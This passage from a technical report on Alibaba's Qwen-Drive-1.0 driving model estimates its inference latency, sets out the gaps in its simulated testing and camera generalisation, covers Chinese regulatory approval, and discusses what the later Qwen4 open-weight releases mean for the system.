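If each image token covers 32 × 32 pixels and the camera images have a 16:9 aspect ratio, the twelve planning images come to about 4,300 tokens, or 4,500 with the prompt. Each token requires about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the language model needs roughly 30 trillion operations to process the images and prompt.

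Writing the reason is limited instead by how fast the processor can read from memory. The VLM produces one token at a time, and each token requires reading nearly all of the language model's weights, about 8.4 GB. The planner reads its 2.1 GB of weights ten times, once for each step from noise to path. It can work on all six candidates together, so extra candidates add little reading.

For a chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second in practice and reads 250 GB per second from memory, the estimate is:

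| Step | What limits the speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Process the images and prompt | Arithmetic | 0.3 s |
| Write a reason of 15 tokens | Reading memory | 0.5 s |
| Generate the trajectories | Reading memory | 0.1 s |
| Total | | 0.9 s |

These are round numbers for an imaginary chip, and they leave out the vision encoder and other overheads, but they show that generating the sentence could take longer than everything else the system does. A car at 50 km/h covers about 12 metres in 0.9 seconds. By the time the plan arrives, the times for its first nine waypoints have already passed. Reinforcement learning on the PAI-AV scenes put the most weight on the first second of the plan.

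One way to shorten the delay is to store each weight in one byte instead of two, which would halve the reading time to about 0.3 seconds for the reason and the path together. But rounding the weights this way can change the model's output, so the team's scores would no longer apply without new tests. Actual savings also tend to be smaller than calculated, because a chip spends time moving intermediate results and scheduling its work.

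Speculative decoding is another option, in which a small, fast network drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Qwen's *Collections* page on Hugging Face lists a recent paper on this method. A car could also follow the previous plan while the VLM generates the next one, but it would react later to anything new.

Using the perception head as a safety check would take more time because its eight camera images need a separate pass through the VLM. Under the same assumption, those images come to nearly 3,600 tokens.

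### What the tests leave open

The Qwen team reports no driving on real roads. Its closed-loop evidence comes from 916 short simulated scenes. By the earlier estimate, the RL version covered about 85 metres per run, or less than 80 kilometres in total. If serious failures occur at random and at a constant rate, a car must drive about three million kilometres without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per million kilometres. Simulation can reduce the need for road testing, but only to the extent that it reproduces what happens on the road.

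It is also unclear how the system would detect a situation it cannot handle. The planner generates a path for any input, even if mud covers a camera, and gives no measure of confidence. Disagreement among the six candidate paths would be an unreliable warning, because the candidates are so similar that they can agree even when they are wrong.

A new maker's cameras would cause problems for both the perception head and the planner. Nobody has measured the perception head's accuracy on unfamiliar cameras, but it at least receives calibration data, which the planner doesn't. Without that data, a change in camera height could make the planner misjudge distances. From a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, a point 15 metres ahead appears about 0.1 radians below the horizon. From 2 metres up, a point 20 metres ahead appears at the same angle. A network that had learned distances from the lower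 camera could therefore place a stop line 5 metres too close when used with the higher one.

The error could be much smaller in practice, because the VLM has other clues, such as the apparent size of cars, and the training recordings came from several camera layouts. But a carmaker should measure the error on its own vehicle rather than assume the network will adapt.

It is also unclear how well the planner would drive in Chinese traffic. It learned its paths from the nuPlan, Waymo and NVIDIA recordings, and the only Chinese road scenes the team mentions in its training data are question-and-answer examples for the VLM. The good result on the Chinese decision test shows that the VLM can often name the right manoeuvre on Chinese roads, but not that the planner can carry it out.

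### Approval for the road

Regulators approve vehicles and their driving systems, so a carmaker would have to prove that everything it builds around the weights is safe. In September 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver-assistance systems, which steer and control the car's speed while the driver remains responsible. The standard, planned to take effect in 2027, would require driver monitoring, data recording, and tests on tracks and public roads.

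Qwen-Drive-1.0 does not include driver monitoring or an event recorder, and its written reasons cannot replace a recorder. The finished car would also need road tests, even if the model had high benchmark scores.

### Use since September and the arrival of Qwen4

Independent researchers have already used the open weights. Zhu and colleagues compared the two planners, and You and colleagues ran tests with passenger instructions.

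There is less evidence that people are building on the model. The paper's Hugging Face page showed two models that cite it, one of them a user's copy of the original weights. This count doesn't include anyone who works with the files privately, as a carmaker probably would.

Alibaba's announced work with the car industry concerns the cockpit. Alibaba Cloud reports that the Chinese carmaker FAW Hongqi uses Qwen in its Lingxi Cockpit, first in the HS6 plug-in hybrid, to interpret vague voice commands and plan tasks with several steps. Alibaba is also adapting Qwen-Omni, a model that accepts several kinds of input, to run on NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor in-car computer and talk with the people in the car. This work could give Alibaba experience with the hardware that a driving model needs, but it isn't evidence that Qwen-Drive-1.0 runs fast enough on it.

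Alibaba has replaced the generation of general models that Qwen-Drive-1.0 is built on. It launched Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November 2026. Unlike with earlier Qwen flagships, the company kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba was to release smaller Qwen4 models openly, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a Chinese news item from the same day.

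The first of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use, coding and long tasks. *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, explains that it accepts text, images and video, and uses only about three billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

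This design would need less arithmetic per token than Qwen3.5-4B, but the car's computer would still have to store all 35 billion parameters. They would take up 70 GB at two bytes each, or 17.5 GB if compressed to half a byte each.

A developer who replaced the VLM with a new one would have to train it on driving data, then retrain the Planning Expert and the perception head. The Planning Expert learned to interpret the keys and values of one particular VLM, and another VLM would encode the same scene in different numbers, perhaps in a different number of layers. The perception head has the same problem. Alibaba's team could reuse most of its training recipe because neither module requires changes inside the VLM, but other developers would first have to rebuild the training data that Alibaba has not listed for download.
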